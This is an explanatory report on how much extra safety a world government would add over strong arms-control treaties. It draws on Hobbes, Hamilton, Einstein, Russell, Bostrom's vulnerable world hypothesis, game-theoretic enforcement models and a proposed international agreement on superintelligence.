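# How Much Safety World Government Would Add to Strong Treaties

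## What is being compared

World government means the union of all humankind under one common political authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, *World Government* (2006), traces the idea from ancient Chinese, Indian and Graeco-Roman thought to Dante, who argued in the early fourteenth century that only a third party with jurisdiction over both sides can settle a dispute between two rulers of equal rank. After the atomic bombings of 1945, advocates argued that world government was needed for survival. Albert Einstein wanted a world government with sole control of offensive weapons, and the United World Federalists, founded in 1947, wanted to turn the United Nations into a federation with power over armaments.

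No world government has ever existed. States have instead relied on agreements with one another, such as arms control treaties, inspections, sanctions and hotlines. These address many of the same dangers while leaving each state sovereign, with final authority over its own territory. How close better agreements could come to the safety of a world government depends heavily on how one defines "agreement" and "government", and writers on the subject define them very differently.

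### Rivalry-driven risk

Two states that could each build a dangerous new weapon may face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. This happens if each would most like to have the weapon alone, would next prefer that neither had it, then that both did, and would least like to go without it while the other builds. Each state is then better off building, whatever the other does, because building gives it an advantage over a rival that holds back and keeps it from being defenceless against a rival that builds. So both build, even though both would have preferred that neither did.

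The race can also start between states with no ambition to get ahead. Each would hold back if it knew the other was doing the same, but neither can see inside the other's laboratories. The international relations scholar Alexander Wendt (2003) describes the resulting spiral in *Why a World State is Inevitable*. A frightened state arms, and its neighbours arm in response, which gives the first state more to fear. The states also compete on quality because a technical lead may decide a war, and weapons grow more destructive over time.

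Governments seldom know which of these races they are in, though it affects how much inspection can achieve. If fear is the only cause, good inspection might stop the race by itself, since each side only needs to know that the other has stopped. If each side would exploit the other's restraint, inspection only lets the honest party find out that its rival has cheated, and something else has to deter cheating.

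Artificial intelligence is a new instance of the problem. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say that developers who fear superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) but race towards it anyway are caught in a collective action problem. They estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both paused, with no enforcement elsewhere, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

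Rivalry-driven risk is the part of catastrophic risk that exists because states compete or cannot trust one another. It excludes asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions, which could happen under any form of government. It also excludes some accidents. A laboratory in a unified world could still leak a pathogen, and a single AI project with no competitors could still lose control of its system, since on Scher and colleagues' account nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI with human values, including regulators and international bodies. Other accidents are rivalry-driven. If a false alarm sets off a nuclear exchange, the exchange counts as rivalry-driven because the missiles were kept ready by two states that feared each other.

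Political order may also affect how well people cope with hazards that politics can't prevent. *Singleton*, a LessWrong forum post on the risks and benefits of one world government, expects such a government to meet a pandemic with one global strategy instead of many national ones. A commenter replies that governments with undivided power at home already mishandle predictable weather and earthquakes along known faults. The commenter seems right that unity would not make governments more competent, but it would still remove quarrels between them during an emergency.

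### Three world orders

Four questions separate the orders under comparison: who makes the rules, who inspects, who punishes, and whether a member can leave.

| | States as they are | Strong treaty regime | Full unification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Each state for itself, plus whatever agreements it accepts | Member states jointly, usually through a council | One final authority, which binds those who disagree |
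| Inspection | Mostly national intelligence; inspectors where a state admits them | Treaty inspectors with rights of access, backed by national intelligence | Officials of the central authority |
| Punishment | Other states, if they choose | Member states, with penalties agreed in advance | The central authority, with force that no member can match |
| Leaving | Yes | Yes, at a price | No right to leave; an attempt is a rebellion |

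US-China dealings over AI in late 2026 are a fair sample of the present order. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). They also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Washington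 had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed chips and export controls among the disputes still open after it.

Such pledges are worth having, but until the two governments specify more, each judges for itself whether it is keeping its word, and the other has to check by its own means and decide how to respond. Firmer arrangements already exist in a few fields, especially nuclear inspection. The baseline for any comparison is therefore a mix of weak and strong agreements, which is some way from lawlessness.

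A strong treaty regime is a set of binding agreements among sovereign states, with inspection and agreed penalties. Members can still break the agreements or leave. Thomas Hobbes thought leagues between states were "profitable for the time they last". Immanuel Kant wanted a looser federation of free states which, according to *World Government*, would secure each member's freedom without acquiring any power like that of a state. A regime with no power to punish would not count as strong here.

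The draft by Scher and colleagues shows what a strong regime might look like. An Executive Council makes the rules. Its first members are the United States and China, and it can admit others. The rules ban training any AI system with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, which is less than some existing models needed, and require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They also restrict research that would advance towards superintelligence. Inspectors get continuing physical access to large collections of AI chips, and national intelligence agencies look for hidden ones. Members also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. There is no world police force, so members enforce the rules themselves, starting with diplomacy and sanctions. If these fail, they may disrupt the offender's AI development by whatever other means they have.

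Such a regime would also put strong pressure on non-members, through export controls and, where incentives are not enough, economic sanctions. But it would still depend on its strongest members continuing to support it. The proposal foresees leaders weighing the risk that someone is secretly building superintelligence against the risk of nullifying the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. It also acknowledges that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

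Unification takes that choice away from the members. The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as an organization with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence within a society. Wendt argues that applying this definition to the world would require three changes: states would have to (1) stop routinely seeing one another as physical threats, (2) treat a threat to one as a threat to all, and (3) hand decisions about the use of force to a higher authority whose rulings would be mandatory and enforceable. Collective security, in which sovereign states promise to defend one another, meets the second condition but not the third.

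A world government could look quite unlike a giant nation. In Wendt's version, politics, culture and economies stay local, no single leader is required, and countries can keep their armies if a common structure can command them. Wendt suggests that a "completed" European Union, extended over the globe, would count. The word "completed" matters because the actual Union lets members leave, as Britain did in 2020. The legal scholar Richard Falk sets a stricter minimum, quoted in *World Government*, that includes compulsory third-party settlement of all disputes, a global legislature backed by enforcement, some centralized leadership, and complete disarmament of states and regions. Because of that disarmament, a province that wanted to break away would first have to build an army, whereas under Wendt's definition it might already have one.

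### Where a treaty shades into a government

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a much wider concept than either, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge.

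Even a moral code could be a singleton. Bostrom imagines a code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people accept it, and can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, those who have not yet joined find it in their interest to do so, and the code spreads to everyone. If it is also detailed enough to coordinate action across the whole world, Bostrom counts it as a singleton, although no one is in charge.

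Bostrom's code, with states in place of people, is close to a description of a successful treaty. The coalition that Scher and colleagues propose would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure, and would put pressure on states that stayed out. If every state joined and none could profit by cheating, the arrangement would have much of what makes Bostrom's code a singleton, at least where AI is concerned. It could not tax or draw borders, and it is debatable whether that disqualifies it. A commenter on *Singleton* gives the contrasting example of the medieval Catholic Church, which collected tithes across Europe while the kingdoms under its spiritual authority fought one another. The commenter wonders whether a "non-sovereign singleton" might deal only with existential risks and leave countries otherwise free.

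Older proposals also combine features of a treaty and a government. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a perpetual and irrevocable alliance of European princes, with a permanent congress to judge their disputes. If a prince defied it, all the others would take up arms against him at common expense. The alliance resembled a government in that nobody could leave, but its force would come from the members' own armies, so it could act only while most of them were willing to fight. Among recent philosophers, Thomas Pogge would give central bodies final authority in some fields and leave it with states in others. Debra Satz calls the choice between sovereign states and an all-powerful world state a false dilemma.

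The wide concept of a singleton can confuse the comparison between world government and treaties. Bostrom writes that all singletons share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems. If so, a treaty that solved them would be close to being a singleton, and the claim that only a singleton can solve them would leave open whether states have to give up their sovereignty. Someone could therefore accept all of Bostrom's case for coordination and still favour treaties.

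From here on, this report uses "full unification" more narrowly, to mean one final authority over the whole world, with a monopoly on major force and no right for any member to leave. The monopoly is the kind Wendt describes, in which national armies may exist but none may act on its own decision. A self-enforcing code does not qualify, because it has no final authority. Neither does Saint-Pierre's league, which lacks the required monopoly on force, or an agency that governs only one technology, because its scope is too narrow. All three count as agreements among states, however strict they are. A world republic and a world dictatorship both qualify as full unification, though they may differ enormously in how safe they are.

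### The share captured

Let R0 be the probability of a global catastrophe over some fixed period under the present order, RT the probability over the same period under a strong treaty regime, and RU the probability under full unification. The share captured is

(R0 − RT) / (R0 − RU)

The denominator is the whole reduction in risk that unification would bring, and the numerator is the reduction that treaties would bring without it. The share is 0 if treaties don't reduce the risk, 1 if they reduce it as much as unification would, and negative if they increase it, for instance by making honest members complacent while a cheat pulls ahead.

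Each of the three risks has a rivalry-driven part and a remainder made up of natural hazards and accidents that no treaty or government would prevent. If that remainder is about the same under all three orders, it cancels out of both lines, and one can estimate the share without knowing how large the remainder is. For the same reason, the share alone doesn't show how large the benefit is. Treaties might capture a small share of a trivial benefit, or nearly all of a very large one and still leave a gap worth closing. This gap is the marginal gain, RT − RU, which equals the total reduction, R0 − RU, multiplied by one minus the share.

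The share can exceed 1, because RU may be higher than RT. Unification ends rivalry between sovereign states, but it may bring dangers that a world of many states does not have. Bostrom compares the main one to putting all one's eggs in one basket: if one state among many goes bad, others can overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reformers, but none of this is possible when the bad government is the only one. A commenter on *Singleton* expects conflicts between states to become conflicts between interest groups inside one state, possibly leading to wars of secession. The post itself treats a stable worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe in its own right, since it would permanently and drastically curtail what humanity could become. RU includes all of these dangers. If together they outweigh the extra protection that unification gives over treaties,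 then RU is higher than RT, the share exceeds 1, and the treaty regime is safer.

The ratio stops being useful if unification is dangerous enough to bring RU up to R0. The denominator is then zero, and if RU exceeds R0, the share is negative even for a treaty regime that works well. In either case, one compares RT with RU directly.

The three probabilities describe orders already in place, so they exclude the danger of the transition. That danger could be large. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, commenting on Saint-Pierre's proposed federation, thought that only a revolution could establish it, and that the revolution might do more harm in a moment than the federation would prevent for ages. The probabilities do include what happens once an order is in place, including its collapse. RT is therefore an average over the years in which the treaties hold and the years after they fail, so it may be high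 even for a regime that works perfectly until its most powerful member leaves.

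## The case that only a single sovereign is enough

Some writers think no treaty can be relied on to last, however well drafted, because the only states that can enforce it are the ones it restrains. They conclude that those states need a ruler above them.

### Hobbes and Hamilton on enforcement

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes considers two people who have made a bargain but not yet carried it out. One of them has to act first, and if no authority stands over them both, that person "does but betray himself to his enemy". Hobbes therefore holds that any reasonable suspicion cancels such a bargain unless some power can force both sides to perform. Two states that have agreed to scrap their missiles are in much the same position, and each has a reason to wait for the other.

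States could disarm in small matched steps, or ask a group of other states to punish any that cheats. Hobbes doubts that such a group would be enough, because members who each follow their own judgement will disagree about how to use their combined strength. A common enemy may unite them for one war, but they will fall out once the enemy is gone or some of them come to see it as a friend. If he is right, a coalition that enforces a treaty would last only as long as its members agreed on which states were a threat.

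Hobbes did not conclude that kings need a sovereign over them. He wrote that they stood permanently in "the state and posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies in neighbouring countries, but that each protected the livelihoods of his own subjects, so their rivalry caused much less misery than anarchy among individuals. His argument therefore supports world government only if war between states has become about as ruinous as life without any government. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was already comparing absolute national sovereignty with Hobbes's war of all against all during the First World War, according to *Bertrand Russell*, a study of his ideas on world government. Nuclear weapons made the comparison much stronger. They also gave states something like the equality Hobbes saw among people, where even the weakest can kill the strongest.

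In 1787 the thirteen American states belonged to a confederation whose Congress could ask them for money and soldiers but could not tax or enlist anyone itself. Alexander Hamilton blamed this arrangement for the confederation's troubles in *The Insufficiency of the Present Confederation to Preserve the Union*, the fifteenth of the Federalist essays. He argued that a union that commands individuals can punish lawbreakers through magistrates and courts, whereas a league of states can punish a member only with its army, so every breach leads to war or goes unpunished.

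Hamilton's *The Federalist 16* describes two ways in which a league can end. In the first, the league goes to war with a member that has broken its rules. The offender seldom fights alone, because other members that have neglected their duties side with it, a large state wins over its neighbours, and foreign powers are glad to help. Hamilton expected the first such war to dissolve the union. In the second, the "more natural death", which he thought had already begun, nobody fights. Members that have kept the rules ask why they should bear more than their share and stop complying too, until "the guilt of all would thus become the security of all". Offenders also have an excuse, because when a state fails to pay, outsiders often cannot tell whether it is unwilling or unable.

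An arms treaty could fail through the gradual neglect Hamilton described, without any member intending to wreck it. One government might admit inspectors late and plead staff shortages, and a rival might then slow its own dismantling. Neither delay would look serious enough to justify sanctions, let alone an attack. Treaty designers usually worry more about dramatic cheating, though gradual neglect requires fewer assumptions about anyone's motives.

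Hamilton also claims that a union makes defiance easier to see. When a league relies on its members' governments to carry out its decisions, a government can defeat one by doing nothing, or by passing a law that only looks like compliance. When a union's laws apply directly to citizens, a state has to obstruct them openly, against the courts and perhaps against its own people. A world authority that licensed laboratories or chip factories directly could prosecute a director who hid a project. A treaty body would have to complain to the director's government, which may have ordered the project.

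If a national government ordered the violation and has an army, the world authority's prosecutor would also have trouble enforcing the law. Hamilton admits that no form of government can always prevent or control the great feuds that spread through a whole nation. The argument shows that a union would need to fight its members less often than a league would, but not that it would never need to. It also depends on the union having both authority over individuals and a monopoly of force, and an institution can have the first without the second. European Union law binds people and companies in 27 countries through their own courts, although the Union has no army and its members may leave. States have been far less willing to accept such authority over weapons. Under the Euratom treaty of 1957, European inspectors deal directly with the operators of civil nuclear plants, but the treaty exempts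 material that a member has set aside for defence.

### The atomic-age movement

Three days after the bombing of Hiroshima, Russell wrote in *The Atomic Bomb* (1945) that either war or civilization would have to end. To end war, he proposed an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs. It would control all uranium, take over every existing bomb and bomb factory, and have enough troops to guard them. Russell thought that nobody could resist such an authority and that the worst to expect was an occasional brief revolt.

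Russell also thought the scheme Utopian, because the United States and the Soviet Union would each insist on keeping the means to exterminate the other. A less desirable alternative was for America to use its temporary lead to impose disarmament on every country outside a close alliance with it, fighting one or two short wars if necessary. Russell expected American respect for international justice to rule that out. His remaining hope was that one power would emerge from the next world war strong enough to make everyone else keep the peace.

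Russell returned to the subject in December 1947 in a lecture to the Royal Empire Society in London, which NZPA reported in *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War*. According to The Spectator (1947), he dismissed resolutions outlawing the bomb as "futile" but spoke well of the Lilienthal report, the American scheme for international control that led to the Baruch Plan. He allowed that inspection and control might in effect stop countries from making atomic weapons in peacetime, but he saw no way to stop them in wartime short of a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons.

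Even if a treaty banning nuclear weapons works perfectly in peacetime, once two major powers are at war, the inspectors leave, physicists still know how to build the weapons, and each side has to assume that the other has started building them. The ban therefore protects people only if something else prevents major wars, or if such wars end before anyone can rebuild. The remaining risk depends on how often great powers would fight without nuclear weapons. They might fight more often than they do now, since many strategists credit those weapons with keeping the peace between them.

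Albert Einstein was the movement's best-known advocate. Wittner (2025), in *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War*, describes him co-founding the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists in 1946 and calling for stronger global governance until his death in 1955. His first plan appeared in the Atlantic Monthly in late 1945, in an article that the broadcaster Raymond Swing ghost-wrote, according to Time's *Einstein on Politics*. In the article, which a newspaper reprinted as *Control of Atomic Bomb*, Einstein wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to hand all their military strength to a world government. The Soviet Union would write the first draft of the constitution, to ease Soviet distrust, and smaller countries could choose whether to join. Einstein admitted that he feared such a government would become a tyranny, but he feared another war more.

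He also argued that approaching world government gradually would bring on the war it was meant to prevent. While the Americans took small steps, they would be keeping the secret of the bomb, other countries would draw their own conclusions about why, and relations would get worse each year.

Two years later, Einstein (1947) gave more detail in *Atomic War or Peace*. Countries would pool their armed forces and keep only local police. The world government would mix the pooled troops and station them away from home, as the Austro-Hungarian Empire had done with its regiments. Its authority would, if possible, cover only security. No member could secede, and Einstein acknowledged that this carried a risk of civil war.

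By then the Soviet Union had rejected supranational control on principle. Einstein proposed to start a world government without the Soviets, while keeping no military secrets, letting Soviet observers into every session and leaving membership open to them. He rightly saw "great peril" in this. A world government without one of the two strongest countries is an alliance, and it leaves in place the rivalry most likely to end in nuclear war. The benefits Einstein claimed for a single sovereign would have arrived only when the last great power joined.

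The advocates disagreed about what to do with a country that refused. According to Perkins (1994), Russell in the late 1940s supported war if the Soviet Union refused to accept world government or international control of atomic energy. Blitz records that Russell and Einstein fell out in 1947 over the roles of the two superpowers and the immediate steps to take. Russell later dropped the idea of force. By 1960 he was writing that world government had to come through a larger and stronger United Nations, and *Russell's View of Life Without World Government* quotes his autobiography as calling for a piecemeal approach. His goal was still a world in which only the United Nations could send forces across borders, but he now expected to reach it through the kind of institution that treaties create.

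In *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn rewrote the United Nations Charter article by article to show what a single sovereign might look like. Every nation would disarm completely, in stages over roughly a decade, and keep only lightly armed police. A United Nations Peace Force of several hundred thousand would then be the world's only army. Countries with larger populations would have more seats in the General Assembly, no country would have a veto, and the organization could prosecute individuals who broke the disarmament rules. It would have few powers beyond those needed to prevent war.

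The plan combines Hobbes's common power with Hamilton's authority over individuals. Its monopoly of force would make it a case of full unification, even though countries would keep most of their own laws. A world government this modest would depend heavily on thorough disarmament. A few hundred thousand soldiers could intimidate countries that had only police forces, but they could not defeat China or the United States as they are now armed.

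### The vulnerable world argument

Einstein and Russell were arguing about one weapon, but Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), argues from technologies that nobody has invented yet. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, or beneficial, and some have been grey, or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and they do not know whether the urn contains a black one.

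His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

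- States cannot watch their populations closely enough to stop nearly every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
- Many different actors hold a wide range of human motives. Most act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

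"Safe first strike" is the case that bears most directly on rivalry between states. By the mid-1960s, each Cold War superpower could expect to retaliate after a surprise attack, largely because its missile submarines were hard to find. Bostrom imagines instead that submarines were easy to track, that one nuclear explosion destroyed other warheads over a much wider radius, and that nobody could detect a missile launch in time to respond. Whichever side struck first would then destroy the other and come through relatively unharmed. Even if both governments preferred peace, fear alone could start a war, because each would know that the other had a reason to strike and that the other knew the same about it.

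Similar incentives could arise without anyone planning an attack. Bostrom's example is a race to build superintelligence, in which the leader may have to launch an unsafe system or lose the lead.

For problems of this type, Bostrom thinks effective global governance makes the solution trivial. The governing institution would order every state to dismantle the dangerous weapons and would inspect as intrusively as necessary. It might also keep its own arsenal in case a state attempted a breakout, a quick move to acquire the banned weapons. But Bostrom assumes a great deal by calling the governance "effective", since an institution that can search any site and overrule any government can enforce a ban almost by definition. It is still unclear whether anything short of a sovereign could be that effective.

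A sovereign would also do more against some black balls than against others. If individuals could make nuclear bombs out of glass, metal and a battery, every country would mainly need close policing within its borders. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, and says that covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of its economic output if the system cost about $140 per person a year. A world government would help mainly by forcing unwilling states to police their people. If the danger came from billions of small polluting acts, it could stop countries from free-riding on one another's efforts. If a physics experiment had a hidden chance of destroying the planet, a world government would not help, because in that scenario even a perfectly coordinated humanity runs the experiment without knowing the danger.

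Bostrom supports narrower measures, such as strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, vetting staff at certain laboratories and tracking dangerous materials. He also gives treaties part of the credit for limiting nuclear weapons to nine states. But he argues that each such measure protects against only a small set of dangers, and perhaps only temporarily. A treaty on pathogens would not protect against a new way to track submarines. For every black ball, governments would have to recognise the danger, negotiate, and bring in the states that had most to gain from staying out, all before the technology was ready to use. He thinks it rash to rely on this, because the superpowers achieved only limited disarmament over decades even though both recognised the nuclear danger. He believes only much stronger policing and global governance would give the world a general ability to stabilise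 itself, including against dangers that no treaty covers yet.

This is probably the best existing argument for unification, because it would hold even if every treaty now in force succeeded. But Bostrom stops well short of concluding that the world needs a single government. He asks only for the ability to solve the few coordination problems whose failure would devastate civilization. He writes that "powerful multilateral institutions" could supply it, as could one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency. He offers no judgement on whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. His paper supports the claim that only a sovereign is enough if one adds Hobbes's or Hamilton's reasons for thinking that multilateral institutions could not hold together under pressure.

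The size of the benefit also depends on whether the urn contains a black ball. Bostrom treats this as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it does not. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a Friendly World Hypothesis, under which technologies that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is. He sees the two as ends of a continuum. For most of his life he implicitly believed in the friendly end, but he now takes the other seriously and has not decided what that should mean for open scientific research. Someone near the friendly end could accept every step of Bostrom's reasoning and still expect unification to add little safety.

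### Four advantages claimed for a sovereign

Together, these writers claim that under a world sovereign, no state could lawfully leave or veto decisions, there would be no rival armies to rearm, and the government could make new rules quickly. Treaties fall short on each of these four points to some degree, but some would add more safety than others.

A sovereign's ban on leaving would matter even in years when nobody wants to leave. Under a treaty, a member whose rival may withdraw next year has a reason to keep its weapons designers employed and its factories ready to switch to arms production, and those preparations alarm the other members. The ban would remove that reason only if the sovereign could put down a rebellion, so its value depends on who controls the armies.

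The most common complaint about leagues is that their members can veto decisions. Hamilton pointed out that every important measure in the American confederation needed the consent of all thirteen sovereign states. The United Nations gave a veto to five countries. The Nation's *Atom Bomb*, an editorial from the start of the atomic age, quotes the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow's remark that the big nations had "created an organization and made laws from which they are exempt". States can write majority voting into a treaty, and some have. But a great power that loses a vote on something vital can threaten to withdraw, which has the same effect as a veto. Removing the veto permanently therefore requires removing the ability to withdraw.

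Both advantages therefore depend on the third, the absence of rival armies. This would also eliminate the safe first strike, because no two forces would be left to fear each other. But it would be hard to make complete, since disarmed countries would still have engineers and factories. Thomas Schelling, the strategist, warned that a disarmed world could see a race to rearm. Einstein's mixed regiments were meant to keep the world's own army from dividing along national lines in such a race. Treaties could offer nothing equivalent to a lasting monopoly of force, but if the monopoly failed, the bans on exit and veto would be unenforceable, much as they would be in a treaty.

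### Would a world legislature be faster?

The slow record of treaties on weapons of mass destruction seems to support the argument that a single sovereign could act faster. Diplomats in Geneva took up a separate ban on chemical weapons in 1968. They finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, and it came into force in 1997, 29 years after they began. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, took less time but did not provide for inspections. Negotiators worked on a protocol to add them from 1995 to 2001. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. The talks collapsed, and a quarter of a century later the convention still has no inspection system.

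A world legislature would have avoided some of these delays. It could have outvoted the United States in 2001, and it would not have needed each country to ratify the result. Cold War distrust caused much of the delay over chemical weapons, since the Soviet Union refused intrusive inspections until 1987. Without rival armies, inspectors would have had fewer military secrets to expose. But the biological talks also ran into a technical problem, because the same equipment and skills can be used to make vaccines or weapons. Under a world government, legislators would still have argued about whether inspections could tell the two apart, and companies would still have lobbied to protect their secrets.

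The European Union gives a rough idea of how fast a legislature of many nations works when no single member has a veto. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024, with many of its duties due to apply later. Three years is much less than 29, but the technology still changed enough in that time that legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models partway through. The comparison also makes legislatures look faster than they are, because the Act exempts military uses, where agreement would have been hardest.

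Treaty bodies can also act quickly once they exist. After the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury in March 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took about 20 months to add Novichok agents to its list of controlled chemicals, with Russia's agreement. The United Nations Security Council, which can bind every state, has acted faster. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered all countries to make financing terrorism a crime. In April 2004, seven months after George W. Bush proposed such a resolution, it ordered them to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. Many governments then took years to pass the laws these orders required, as Hamilton would have predicted of a body that legislates for states.

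In all three cases the great powers agreed, and none of the rules took away a weapon that one of them wanted to keep. A sovereign would save the most time where the great powers disagree, perhaps turning decades into a few years. But a few years could be too long for the emergencies that worry Bostrom most. He imagines a discovery spreading online and leaving hours or days to respond, and he concludes that the means of responding would have to exist beforehand. Any legislature would be too slow. An executive with standing emergency powers might be quick enough, and states could create one by treaty if they were willing to obey it. Bostrom notes that a dominant power could impose rules faster than states could negotiate them, but he also lists bureaucratic sclerosis among the likely faults of a world government, which would be further from its citizens than any government has been.

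## The case that enforceable agreements are enough

Much of the work on cooperation in economics and political science since the 1980s suggests that states can often hold one another to an agreement without a ruler, provided that each can see what the others are doing and expects to go on dealing with them. Hobbes and Hamilton had both expected such agreements to fail once keeping them became inconvenient. If the later work is right, a world government would add little to what its members could have agreed among themselves.

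### Why there is usually a deal to be made

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why governments ever fight when they could settle beforehand and avoid the losses of war. Suppose two people have to divide $100. Either can choose to fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

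More generally, let p be state A's chance of winning a war, and let a and b be A's and B's losses from the fighting itself, as shares of the prize. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both would do better than war under any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. That range is a + b wide, which is the total loss from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The argument also assumes that the states can divide the thing in dispute. Fearon thinks they usually can, because they can add money or concessions on other matters.

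Much the same reasoning applies to a weapons ban. Suppose a ban would leave one state better off by 50 and its rival worse off by 10, because the rival expected to win the race. A world government could overrule the rival. Without one, the first state could pay the rival 20, and both would be better off than if they had raced. States can also compensate each other with concessions. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the deal that got Soviet missiles out of Cuba. As long as the states themselves judge that the gains from a ban exceed the losses, and the winners can compensate the losers, some bargain would give every state a reason to accept the ban that a world government would have imposed.

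Fearon gives two main reasons why states miss such bargains. One is that governments have secrets and a motive to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese could not correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians would have dismissed a boast, and a detailed explanation would have revealed Japan's plan. The other reason is that a state's promise may not be believed, because everyone can see that the state would later gain by breaking it.

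A treaty regime therefore needs inspectors to reduce the secrecy, and it needs penalties to make the promises believable. The penalties look harder to provide, because no court has the authority over states to impose them.

### When an agreement enforces itself

Members can sometimes punish a cheat themselves by ending their cooperation with it. The table shows an assumed yearly value for each outcome of the arms race described earlier, with A's payoff first in each cell.

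| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A builds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two states meet only once, both build and end up with 1 instead of 3. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) writes that in a single round of this game, decentralization is "fatal to the collective good".

Now suppose they face the same choice every year, and both adopt a simple rule: hold back until the other builds, then build for ever. Let d be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. It is lower if the government is impatient, and also if it thinks the relationship may soon end. Holding back for ever is worth

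3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)

Cheating earns 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year, which is worth

5 + d/(1 − d)

Holding back is at least as good as cheating when d is 1/2 or more. At d = 0.8, holding back is worth 15 and cheating is worth 9, so neither government needs an outside enforcer to make it comply. At d = 0.4, cheating is worth slightly more, and the agreement collapses.

The threat is believable because once one side is building, the other prefers to build too. But it works only if the other side notices the cheating. If a cheat can collect 5 a year for n years before its rival reacts, the condition becomes dⁿ ≥ 1/2. At d = 0.8, the agreement survives a delay of three years but not four. Better inspection can therefore partly substitute for a stronger penalty.

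The model also has an outcome in which both states build every year, because neither gains by being the only one to stop. So repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The rule in the example is also dangerous, because one false alarm would end the agreement for good. Real governments would want a milder response that they could withdraw once the offender complied.

States would also have to choose which agreement to enforce. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) models cooperation in two stages, in which states first bargain over terms and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Caring more about the future makes an agreement easier to enforce but can make it harder to reach. If a treaty will last for decades, a slightly better share is worth a long delay, and each side may hold out for it. Fearon thinks this helps explain the early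 Cold War arms competition. A world government could end such a deadlock by decree, but its founders would first have to agree on a constitution. Because nobody could leave it, they would have even more reason to hold out for better terms.

### How many states have to agree

Some states may leave the work to others when an agreement has nearly two hundred members, a problem that is easier to control between two states because each knows whom to punish. In an essay for the Cato Institute, the law professor Ilya Somin replies that most global problems require cooperation from only a few major powers. The United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China produce most of the world's greenhouse gases and have most of its banks, so an agreement among them could achieve a great deal even if everyone else ignored it. He adds that free riding within such a small group would be self-defeating,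 because each member is so large that the arrangement would probably collapse without it.

That last step does not always hold. Suppose each of five powers pays 3 to cut its pollution, and each cut is worth 1 to every one of the five. If all five cut, each gains 5 − 3 = 2. If one stops, it gains 4, and the remaining four still gain 1 each. They could threaten to abandon the agreement, but carrying out the threat would reduce their own gain from 1 to 0. The other three would have nothing left to gain from the agreement only if a second member quit. So Somin's argument works when every member is indispensable, or when the others can punish a quitter without losing much themselves.

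Somin also accepts that honest disagreement could prevent the powers from acting, but expects the same disagreements inside a world government, unless it were a dictatorship or a narrow oligarchy. (His larger objection to world government is the risk of tyranny.)

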